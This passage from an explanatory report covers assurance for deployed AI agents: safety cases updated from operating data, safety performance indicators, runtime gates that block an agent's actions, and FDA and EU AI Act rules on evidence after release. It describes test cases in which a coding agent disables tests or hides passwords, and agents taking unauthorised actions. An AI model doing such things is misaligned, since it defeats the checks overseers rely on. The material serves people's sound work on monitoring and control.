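So a slow Level 3 assessment of a fast-changing agent would be out of date most of the time. Hsu and colleagues mainly propose grading changes, so that some void the Profile, some require only a partial retest and cosmetic ones have no effect. They don't yet know where to draw the lines between these grades. If a bank draws them too loosely, its Profiles will stay valid longer but provide less assurance.

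A bank can also avoid the gap by testing a change before it goes live, but it has to know about the change in advance. The National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require vendors to give notice of material changes. To leave time for testing, the notice period should be at least as long as the retest. To catch unannounced model switches like those Yang recorded, the bank would have to check the model's name on every call.

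We don't yet know whether Profiles are worth their cost. The draft gives no cost figures or results from real deployments. Hsu and colleagues propose starting with a shared vocabulary, then having institutions produce Level 1 Profiles and measure the effort. They would stop if the Profiles proved expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions. At Level 2, they hope for findings that surprise the banks, such as documented controls that nobody had switched on.

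If the tests find few surprises, the bank may be well run or the tests may be weak. To tell which, the bank could plant known faults, such as an extra permission, in a test copy and count how many the software finds.

Measuring the effect on incidents will take longer. Banks will probably seek Level 3 for their riskiest agents, so verified agents could have more incidents than unverified ones even if verification helps. A bank could run a fairer test by introducing Profiles in randomly chosen business units first and comparing those units with the ones that don't have Profiles yet. Serious incidents may be too rare to give a clear result, so the bank would also have to count near misses, including blocked transfers and excess permissions.

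Hsu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Banks and vendors have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and at Levels 1 and 2 they assess themselves. The draft's main defence is to treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled. A Profile also doesn't establish that an agent is fair, complies with consumer law or is secure against attack. Banks with old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach, and Hsu and colleagues advise close scrutiny of such agents, whatever their claimed tier. They haven't decided whether the framework should accommodate these agents or just record the missing list as a gap.

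## Safety cases that are updated from operating data

A bank's Agent Reliability Profile lapses when somebody makes a listed change to the agent, but a deployment can also become riskier without one. Staff may loosen a control to save time, see that nothing goes wrong, and loosen it a little more. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift. They compare it to keeping up with speeding traffic, which isn't always unsafe but raises the risk. To detect drift, an organisation has to write down why it thinks the system is safe, then measure whether those reasons still hold.

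### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in many industries use a safety case to explain why they think a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. An assumption is a condition that the argument relies on without proving it.

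| Part | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes an unauthorised action |
| Argument | The payment credential blocks large refunds that lack approval, and the agent almost never attempts anything else it shouldn't |
| Evidence | A blocked attempt to pay $101; the results of many test runs |
| Assumptions | Test requests resemble real ones; the shop notices every unauthorised action |

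The assumptions in a safety case can go out of date even if the evidence was sound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt a model and build software around it, plus some further training. Once these allowances run out, the developer has to prepare a new case.

Software can find some of the outdated evidence. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact versions of everything used to produce it. If a test used version 7 of the agent's instructions and the shop now runs version 8, a program can flag the test. Jaradat and Graydon hadn't yet built the check, and it would miss a change in what customers ask for.

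### Measurements that can prove a claim false

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposes that engineers revise the safety argument throughout a system's life in response to monitoring. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires those who follow it to do something similar using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines these indicators more exactly. Each needs a measurement, a threshold and a claim that is false if the measurement crosses the threshold.

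A safety indicator needs a threshold as well as a measurement, so most of the numbers on a dashboard don't qualify. Engineers may know that a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, but they also have to work out how many misses the whole vehicle can tolerate. For the refund agent, unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs, with a threshold of one, could be a safety indicator, but average reply time isn't one.

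A single incident doesn't always breach a safety case's threshold, because the case may allow, for example, one incident of that type per 100 million kilometres. Koopman and Kane therefore recommend looking at the whole fleet's record.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 requires companies to use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as lagging indicators, which count harm after it happens. For the refund agent, a wrong payment is a lagging indicator and a blocked attempt at one is a leading indicator. The standard also requires engineers to record which configuration each measurement came from, so that they don't attribute one deployment's results to another.

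### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a conventional controller keeps it near the runway centreline. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway with poor visibility and no crosswind.

The risk model starts with causes, such as a faulty controller or hidden runway markings. Either can take the aircraft too far from the centreline, and from there off the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent this, including perception failover, which disengages the neural network when its position estimate goes wrong, and emergency braking, which is the last barrier.

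The indicators come from the model. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is one overrun per million taxi operations. The first indicator is the number of overruns in a million operations, with a threshold of one. If a tenth of all operations take place in the conditions above, Denney and Pai instead count overruns in 100,000 such operations. That is lenient, because one overrun per 100,000 in these conditions would use up the allowance and leave nothing for the other 90% of operations.

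Overruns are too rare to give much warning, so the barriers have indicators too. In an invented series of 32 flight tests, perception failover fails 8 times, a reliability of 75%. Denney and Pai set the failover's threshold at two failures in ten operations. That sample is very small, so a barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed two failures in about 47% of such samples.

Now suppose the operator wants to get aircraft off the runway faster, so it lets the neural network stay in control for longer before disengaging it. In the next ten operations, perception failover fails four times by the original definition. Keeping that definition is essential, because relaxing it along with the barrier would have left some of these failures out of the data.

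Denney and Pai update the estimate with Bayes' theorem. They assume that each operation is an independent trial with the same chance of success, and their choice of starting distribution reduces the calculation to adding up the counts:

(24 + 6) successes / (32 + 10) trials = 30/42 ≈ 71%.

They revise the frequency of hidden markings in the same way, from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210, and put both results back into the risk model. They then suppose that the operator also delays emergency braking.

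| | As approved | Perception failover relaxed | Emergency braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of perception failover | 75% | 71% | 71% |
| Chance of hidden markings | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.6 | 2.4 | about 24 |
| Risk compared with the approved level | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

After the first change, the risk stays in the same broad category, so a manager who checked only the category would miss the increase. The risk ratio in the last row shows it, and Denney and Pai suggest following the ratio's trend. After the second change, the risk exceeds the acceptable level, possibly before any accident has occurred. At 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, the operator would have about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an overrun.

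The example shows convincingly why barriers need their own indicators, but its figures are illustrative and there is little data. The fall from 75% to 71% is about half a standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. The prototype software also uses only the averages in the risk model and ignores the uncertainty around them.

The two updates are also hard to reconcile. The update for hidden markings assumes that markings were hidden in only four of the ten operations, the four in which perception failover failed. If so, failover may not have been needed in the other six, yet the first update counts those six as successes. Without them, its reliability falls to 24/36, or 67%. The refund shop could make the same mistake by counting every small refund as a success for the control on large ones.

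### Matching the indicators to the argument

Denney and Pai also define what it means for a set of indicators to be consistent with a safety case. Let *F* be the operation that extracts the indicators from an argument, and *G* the operation that builds a bare argument around a set of indicators. For any set of indicators *m* and any argument *a*, they require

*F*(*G*(*m*)) = *m* and *G*(*F*(*a*)) ≤ *a*.

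The equation means that building an argument around a set of indicators and then extracting the indicators gives back the same set. The inequality means that the full argument contains at least the reasoning in the bare one. In practice, every number the argument relies on needs an indicator, and the argument must use every indicator. The shop's case fails this condition if it assumes that few customers claim more than $100 but nobody measures how many do.

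The bare argument works backwards through the risk model, from an overrun to its causes and the barriers against it. The reasoning is that an overrun is unlikely enough because its causes are as rare as stated and the barriers work as well as stated. Each of those statements has an indicator. Denney and Pai only outline this argument, and it doesn't yet cover replacing one barrier with another.

### AI systems that keep changing

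Lee and colleagues adapt the idea to AI systems whose owners keep changing the model, data or tools. The claim in their pattern is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support this claim: the owner followed a formal procedure for changes, the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, the safety performance indicators are within preset limits, and there is a record that somebody approved the updated case.

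A small test comparing two versions can easily miss a real drop in the pass rate, as the calculations for Claude showed. Small drops can also add up. If each update is allowed to lower the pass rate by one point, ten updates can take it from 95% to 85% even though each one passes its comparison with the previous version. It seems safer to compare each version with the one the organisation originally approved, as Denney and Pai do with their risk ratio.

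We don't have evidence on how well the pattern works. In Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI system replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders. The study uses a different pattern, one for comparing a new system with the human process it replaces.

Agents can also change between updates, because many of them store memories of past work. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, runtime assurance, requires an agent's stored information and actions to keep satisfying the properties that its developers validated before release. Developers should save copies of the memory so that operators can return to an earlier state, and whoever monitors for drift shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports. Every week, the shop could rerun a fixed set of tests on the refund agent with a copy of its current memory.

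### Thirty thousand clean runs

The refund agent's claim was that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes an unauthorised action. As with the bank's floors, an agent with a true rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand clean tests therefore support only a rate below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the permitted rate. The shop needs about 30,000 clean runs to support its claim. An agent that takes an unauthorised action once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without one. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs.

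The runs must also be independent. Running the same 100 requests 300 times gives 30,000 results, but if the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the request, the shop learns little more than it would from running each request once.

When the agent changes, the count of earlier runs becomes weaker evidence because those runs came from a different deployment. Suppose the shop handles 500 refunds a day and changes the agent every 30 days. Each version completes 15,000 runs, so even a perfect record supports only a claim that unauthorised actions occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 runs. The shop can combine the versions' runs if it has good reason to think the change didn't affect unauthorised actions, but then the claim depends on that reason as well as the count.

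A change in traffic has a similar effect. Suppose the agent fails on 1 in every 1,000 claims above $100 and never on other requests. If these claims are 2% of requests, the agent fails once in 50,000 runs and has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the shop starts selling expensive furniture and these claims rise to 20% of requests, the same agent fails once in 5,000 runs.

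Undetected failures are the largest source of error in the calculation. If the shop detects a share *d* of unauthorised actions, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). At 50% detection, the shop needs 60,000 apparently clean runs to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If its checks can't detect a certain type of failure, such as refunds to the wrong customer, clean runs provide no evidence about that type, however many there are.

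For some actions, relying on a control takes much less work than counting mistakes. If the payment credential rejects every refund above $100 that lacks a supervisor's approval, the shop can test that control directly. It would still need to count the mistakes that the credential can't block. During a trial in which supervisors must approve every refund, the shop should count mistakes in all the refunds the agent proposes, including those that supervisors reject. Otherwise it will overestimate the agent's reliability.

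### Revising confidence during operation

A long record can hide a recent problem, because a few new failures barely change the total. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, add a penalty for each violation to correct this. Their method gives each claim three numbers that add up to one. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

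belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Herd and Heinemann tried the method on software that finds traffic cones for a self-driving car. In tests the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief in its performance started at 0.956, disbelief at 0.043 and uncertainty at less than 0.001. They then raised the uncertainty because the quality of the test data was uncertain.

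As the car drives, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method adds the ten results to the record, then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Adding them to the test record without the extra uncertainty lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The new window on its own has a disbelief of 2/12. If the penalty moves one sixth of the belief to match, belief falls to about 0.80.

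In simulated drives, belief dropped after violations and rose slowly when there were none. A short drive at night left some uncertainty because it produced little evidence. So the method worked as its designers intended, but they didn't test whether low belief predicts accidents, or whether a simple alarm on the number of violations would work as well.

The simulation also provided the true position of every cone, whereas the shop may learn of a wrong payment only when the bank statement arrives. The method treats each group of ten frames as independent, although a cone hidden in one group may well stay hidden in the next. A belief of 0.80 is therefore better read as a warning level than as an 80% chance that the claim is true.

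Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop persists, so that operators don't keep reversing their decisions. That seems right for a noisy quality score, but a confirmed unauthorised payment is rare and serious enough to act on immediately.

### Restrict, hand over or stop

Lower confidence improves safety only if it changes what the agent may do. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes Runtime Assurance Contracts, which set out those changes in advance. Before each consequential action, software checks a list of mandatory conditions, or gates. Each gate passes, fails or returns "unknown". The action goes ahead only if every gate that applies has passed, so both missing and bad evidence block it.

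The contract also specifies whether the system next retries the step, switches to another component, asks a person, waits in a safe state or stops. An approval applies only to the versions and inputs that the reviewer saw, and lapses if any of them changes before the action. If the action needs a reviewer and none is available in time, the system waits or stops.

A contract for the refund agent might include these rules:

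| What happened | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The order record is out of date | Fetches it again and retries |
| The payment provider changed its refund tool | Restricts the agent to drafting refunds until the shop has repeated the tests |
| The customer's claim changed after approval | Returns it to the supervisor |
| No supervisor is available | Holds the refund |
| Unauthorised payments crossed the threshold | Stops all payments and hands open cases to staff |

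Zabolotnii tested the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contained a violation, such as a hidden password or a disabled test. At first the gates let through 7 of the 87 violations. After Zabolotnii used the same cases to improve the gates, they let through no violations and wrongly refused 2 of the 87 harmless changes.

An alternative rule added up weighted warning signals and refused the action if the total reached 0.6. It let through 80 violations. The weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so no single signal could trigger a refusal, however serious it was. Averaging test results before a launch has the same weakness. Zabolotnii proves that, for on/off signals, the weighted rule matches the gates on every case only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that both use the same detectors and that each signal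 sometimes occurs alone. When the threshold was low enough, the two performed identically.

A second set of cases, 79 new violations written by another company's model that hadn't seen the gates, was much harder. The gates let through 35. Some of these were fake passwords or problems the gates weren't designed to catch, but the gates also missed 16 of the 62 violations they should have caught. The tuned score missed exactly the same cases because, as with the refund count, a careful decision rule can't catch violations that no detector covers.

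Zabolotnii also wrote 18 sequences to test approvals and changing evidence. The full contract handled all 18 as intended, compared with 13 for a version that kept old approvals after a change. This supports making approvals lapse after a change, though Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the intended answers. In a final trial with 72 attempted actions, the contract matched every label assigned by two AI judges, but so did a separately written system with the same features. No situation in the trial required waiting for a reviewer.

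Zabolotnii warns that blocking an action can itself cause harm, for example by delaying medical care. A shop that stops its agent and hands 500 refunds a day to staff needs about eight people if each can handle 60. Without them, managers will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has fixed it. Ratiu and colleagues say vehicle operators can lower speeds, shrink the permitted area or, in the extreme case, ground the fleet. The shop could similarly keep the agent running only for small refunds to returning customers, provided its evidence covers those refunds separately.

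### Bias, invented numbers and late warnings

A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this objection to safety cases for years, and the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 supports it. The review, which Hawkins quotes, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

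UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 prescribes the topics a safety case must cover. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the people writing the case decide what "safe" means. They may also choose indicators that are unlikely to cause them trouble.

Hawkins responds by requiring the team to look for ways each step of the argument could be wrong and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the team updates it during operation. This is sensible, but Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump and doesn't measure whether it reduces bias. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who research safety cases themselves, found very little systematic research on whether they are worth their cost. They note that the same is true of most safety activities, and that the lack of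 research doesn't show that safety cases fail.

Confidence numbers can also give a false impression of precision. Herd and Heinemann chose the starting weight of 2, the ten-frame window and the 50% threshold, and other choices would give other levels of belief. Denney and Pai acknowledge similar doubts about calculating the probability of rare accidents, but argue that the risk ratio partly avoids these doubts because it measures change in risk instead of absolute risk.

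That helps only if the model includes the main risks. If it omits a cause that adds a constant 10 overruns per 100,000 operations, the first change to the aircraft raises the total from 11.6 to 12.4, so the true ratio is 1.07, not 1.49. Simple counts with their 3/*n* bound depend on fewer choices, so an organisation should probably report them next to any confidence score.

Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that even leading indicators may not leave enough time to prevent harm. They propose further indicators to measure how well the existing ones work, including a count of losses that occurred without any earlier warning from the lower levels of the safety case. This count can't prevent the first such loss, but it shows where the warnings are failing. If three of the shop's four unauthorised payments came without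 a blocked attempt or any other early sign, the shop needs to measure something new, because a stricter threshold on its existing indicators probably wouldn't have caught them.

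## Legal duties to keep evidence after release: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

Most organisations that keep a safety case for an AI agent do so by choice, but US medical device law and the EU AI Act require some companies to keep evidence about an AI system after its release and to renew it when the system changes. The US medical device regulator can approve certain changes in advance. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", although the EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

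### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it generally has to apply again. This is slow for manufacturers that want to retrain their AI software every few months. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application, then make them later without applying again.

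The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers three routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest. It recommends that each plan have three parts.

A hypothetical device shows how they work. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications after surgery. Its maker retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients to improve its accuracy for the elderly. Suppose the maker sells the program in the United States and writes this plan (the details and figures are invented):

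- Description of modifications. The maker will retrain the model on newer patient records. The program's purpose, inputs and type of output will stay the same.
- Modification protocol. This sets out which data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and how it will release the update. One pass mark concerns sensitivity, the share of patients with complications whom the program had flagged as high-risk. Sensitivity may not fall by more than two points in any age group.
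- Impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each planned change, and of all of them together. The combined assessment matters because changes that look good separately can fail together, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A weak plan is most likely to go wrong in its protocol. If the test data include only 40 patients under 50 who had complications, one extra missed patient lowers that group's sensitivity by 2.5 points, so the two-point limit means very little. FDA reviewers can object to this before the maker has retrained the model and has a finished update to defend.

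The planned update then goes through these steps:

1. Authorisation. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
2. Retraining. A year later, the maker retrains the model on the kind of data that the protocol specifies.
3. Testing. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 86% for patients over 75 and falls from 82% to 81% for those under 50, so the update passes. If it had fallen to 79%, the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version.
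4. Release. The maker files the results in its quality system, updates the labelling and tells hospitals what has changed. It doesn't send the FDA a new application.
5. Monitoring. The maker compares the new predictions with what happened to patients. Because the program predicts deaths within 30 days, the first useful results arrive a month after release.

If the maker also wants the program to recommend doses of anaesthetic, the maker needs a new application even if the model stays the same, because the plan doesn't cover this new purpose. Retraining the model on a new type of input, such as data from patients' watches, would probably also require a new application, since the FDA has reviewed no method for testing that change.

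The FDA has given more guidance on planning changes to AI devices than on monitoring their effects. Mirto and colleagues note that its guidance on change control plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a risk score that slowly becomes less accurate may never cause an injury that anyone traces back to it.

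### How the EU AI Act links its evidence

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two main situations. Annex I covers AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The shop's refund agent almost certainly falls outside both.

The EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems form a loop. The company identifies risks and tests its controls against metrics chosen in advance (Article 9). It records the design and the results in technical documentation (Article 11). The system logs events automatically, partly so that people can spot new risks and substantial modifications (Article 12), and its design lets a person oversee and stop it (Article 14). The company sets out its procedures, including those for changing the system, in a quality management system (Article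 17). A conformity assessment then checks whether the system meets the requirements (Article 43). After release, the company collects data from live use under a monitoring plan (Article 72), which is part of the technical documentation, and uses the findings to revise its list of risks.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal definitions of the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells an AI recruitment agent to a retailer, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

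| Evidence | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, control and test them (Article 9) | Follow the instructions for use (26); in some cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights (27) |
| Documentation | Write it (11) and keep it for ten years (18) | No equivalent file |
| Logs | Build in logging (12); keep the logs it controls for at least six months (19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (26) |
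| Human oversight | Design the system for it (14) | Assign competent people (26) |
| Quality and conformity | Run a quality system (17); complete the assessment (43) | None |
| Monitoring | Follow a plan throughout the system's life (72) | Watch the system, warn the provider of risks and suspend use if necessary (26) |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days (73) | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities (26) |

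A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule is valuable for agents because companies often want to change the prompt first after an incident.

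The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Anthropic found one of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents about seven months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs as early as the Act allows would no longer have had the logs from such an incident. The Act also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

A deployer can also become a provider without writing any software. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this can happen if a company uses a general-purpose tool to build an agent that sifts CVs, or puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system. A retailer that did either would need its own technical documentation and conformity assessment.

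### Which EU duties apply on 6 December 2026

Commentary from mid-2026 may give outdated dates for the AI Act because the dates changed that summer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates and took effect on 27 July. It kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which include the definition of high-risk systems and most of the duties in the table above.

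| Rules | Start date | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and staff training in AI (Articles 4 and 5) | 2 February 2025; new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 | In force |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content (50) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market | In force |
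| High-risk rules for Annex III uses (6 to 27) | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk rules for Annex I products (6 to 27) | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |
| Conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports (43, 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but probably with little effect yet |

The last row needs explaining. The Omnibus didn't postpone Articles 43, 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* correctly gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems isn't in force yet.

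The amended Article 111 supports the same conclusion, because it exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers almost the whole Act, including monitoring and incident reports. The EU also gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be odd if providers already had to follow such plans. So a company that sells a recruitment agent today probably has no enforceable duty under Article 72 or 73. This isn't explicit in the Omnibus, however, and a cautious provider would report a serious incident anyway.

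The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires makers to monitor their products after sale, so the maker of the surgical risk program would have to monitor it even before 2028.

The exemption for older systems could lead providers to put off improvements or describe them as minor. A provider that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, but other systems have none.

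### When does a change need fresh approval?

In the United States, a significant change needs a new application unless an authorised plan covers it. The EU test, in Article 3(23), has a similar shape. A change is a substantial modification if

the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, **and** it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements **or** alters the intended purpose.

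Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance in both the initial assessment and the technical documentation.

| Change to the surgical risk program | FDA | EU AI Act, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| A display fault is fixed, with no effect on predictions | No new application | No new assessment |
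| The maker retrains the model within the plan | No new application | No new assessment, if the plan was part of the original one |
| The maker switches to a different model, which the plan doesn't mention | New application if the change is significant | New assessment if the switch affects compliance |
| The program starts recommending doses | New application | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

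The results look similar under both systems, but who gives approval differs. The FDA itself decides whether a plan is good enough. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. Medical devices usually need assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation that is not a regulator. Reapproving a recruitment agent can therefore mean that the provider repeats its own checks and signs a new declaration.

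Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, which says that when a modified product needs a new assessment, companies need not repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. As with any invalidation rule, the provider still has to know which aspects those are.

The hardest cases are small changes with large effects. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's HR staff use the vendor's settings page to adjust how an AI system scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. In another, the retailer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups. It is unclear whether either change counts as substantial, and Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of examples, as EU medical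 device authorities have done for software.

A planned update can also cause harm through another program. In Schnurr's hospital, a second program monitors ward patients and sounds an alarm when their condition worsens. Its alarm limits depend on the surgical risk score and are looser for low-risk patients. Suppose the retrained model moves 50 out of every 1,000 patients from high to low risk, and five of them later deteriorate. If the ward program catches 95% of such cases with tight limits and 80% with loose ones, it will miss an average of 1 of the five instead of 0.25. Neither maker needs fresh approval, because the update complied with its plan and the ward program hasn't changed.

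Neither approval test deals with this well. Only the hospital can see both programs. As a deployer, it has to monitor them, but it doesn't have to test how they work together. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may help in some cases. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines treat linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system when their combined purpose is high-risk. But the guidelines are about classification and don't specify which of several vendors would have to reassess the combined system.

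### Agents whose model supplier updates them often

The surgical risk program changes when its maker decides to retrain it, but many agents depend on a model that another company updates on its own schedule. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a recruitment system with a newer version, and the replacement significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it.

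An FDA-style plan fits such updates badly. The maker has to describe each change and assess its impact, but it can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet. A narrower plan might work, allowing the maker to move to the supplier's next version only if the new model passes a fixed set of tests, with the same tools, permissions and purpose as before. The impact assessment would still be weak, because a new general-purpose model can differ from the old one in ways those tests don't measure.

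The EU test is more flexible and easier to abuse. A provider that assesses itself can write an initial assessment broad enough to cover almost any later update. Schnurr calls the breadth of this assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. A statement such as "we may replace the model at any time" should not count as planning, because it sets no limits and specifies no tests. The Commission's guidance on substantial modification could exclude such statements.

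Schnurr suggests that the guidance should also cover changes around the model, including new tools, revised system prompts, replaced safety filters and changed human oversight arrangements. These components make up most of a deployment identity.

Under either law, the safest practice is to keep the agent on one model version and switch to a new one only after testing it. This works until the supplier retires the old version. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and a new assessment takes 90 days, the provider will have to switch the agent off for a month or run it on a model that nobody has assessed.

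An agent's purpose can also change without any update. Schnurr imagines a general office assistant that gains the ability to plan and use tools, then starts to contribute to a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. Article 25(1)(c), which turns a deployer into a provider, is written for cases where a person chose the new purpose. An organisation can reduce the risk of such a change more reliably by denying the assistant access to HR records than by waiting for the law to settle who is responsible.

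### Paperwork without assurance

A common criticism of such laws is that companies can produce all the required documents without making their systems safer, and research gives this some support. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of practical tools for responsible AI, such as audit logs, drift monitors and release gates. They found that the tools rarely connect live measurements, model history, human accountability and compliance evidence. Many of the studies propose a design or prototype, and fewer test one in realistic conditions. The two reviewers' initial agreement on which full papers to include was low (0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, Mirto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a separate search, which makes the finding more credible.

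So the AI Act requires a loop that few published tools can close. The EU has responded mainly by allowing more time and flexibility. In the Omnibus, legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and said that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They also replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one from the Commission, so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisation. This should reduce pointless form-filling, but it doesn't strengthen the remaining evidence, and authorities may find it harder to compare providers' monitoring.

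Standards bodies are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones, and a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Quality management is a useful start, but it is the area closest to paperwork. A company can follow a sound procedure for approving changes and still approve a bad agent if its tests are poor.

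The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers to look beyond a company's documents. The Office can inspect the company's premises and order it to preserve data and give access to an AI system. These powers mostly cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model, or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still oversee a recruitment agent that a small company builds on someone else's model, and some countries have been slow to set up those authorities.

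### Evidence split between supplier and deployer

No single company holds all the evidence about a deployed agent. The model supplier knows how it trained and changed the model, the provider has the test results, and the deployer sees what happens in use. Cobalt, a law firm, describes passing technical documentation between these companies as a continuing cost. If a retailer's recruitment agent begins to reject older applicants, the retailer may notice but not know whether the cause was a new model, a new prompt or a change in who applied.

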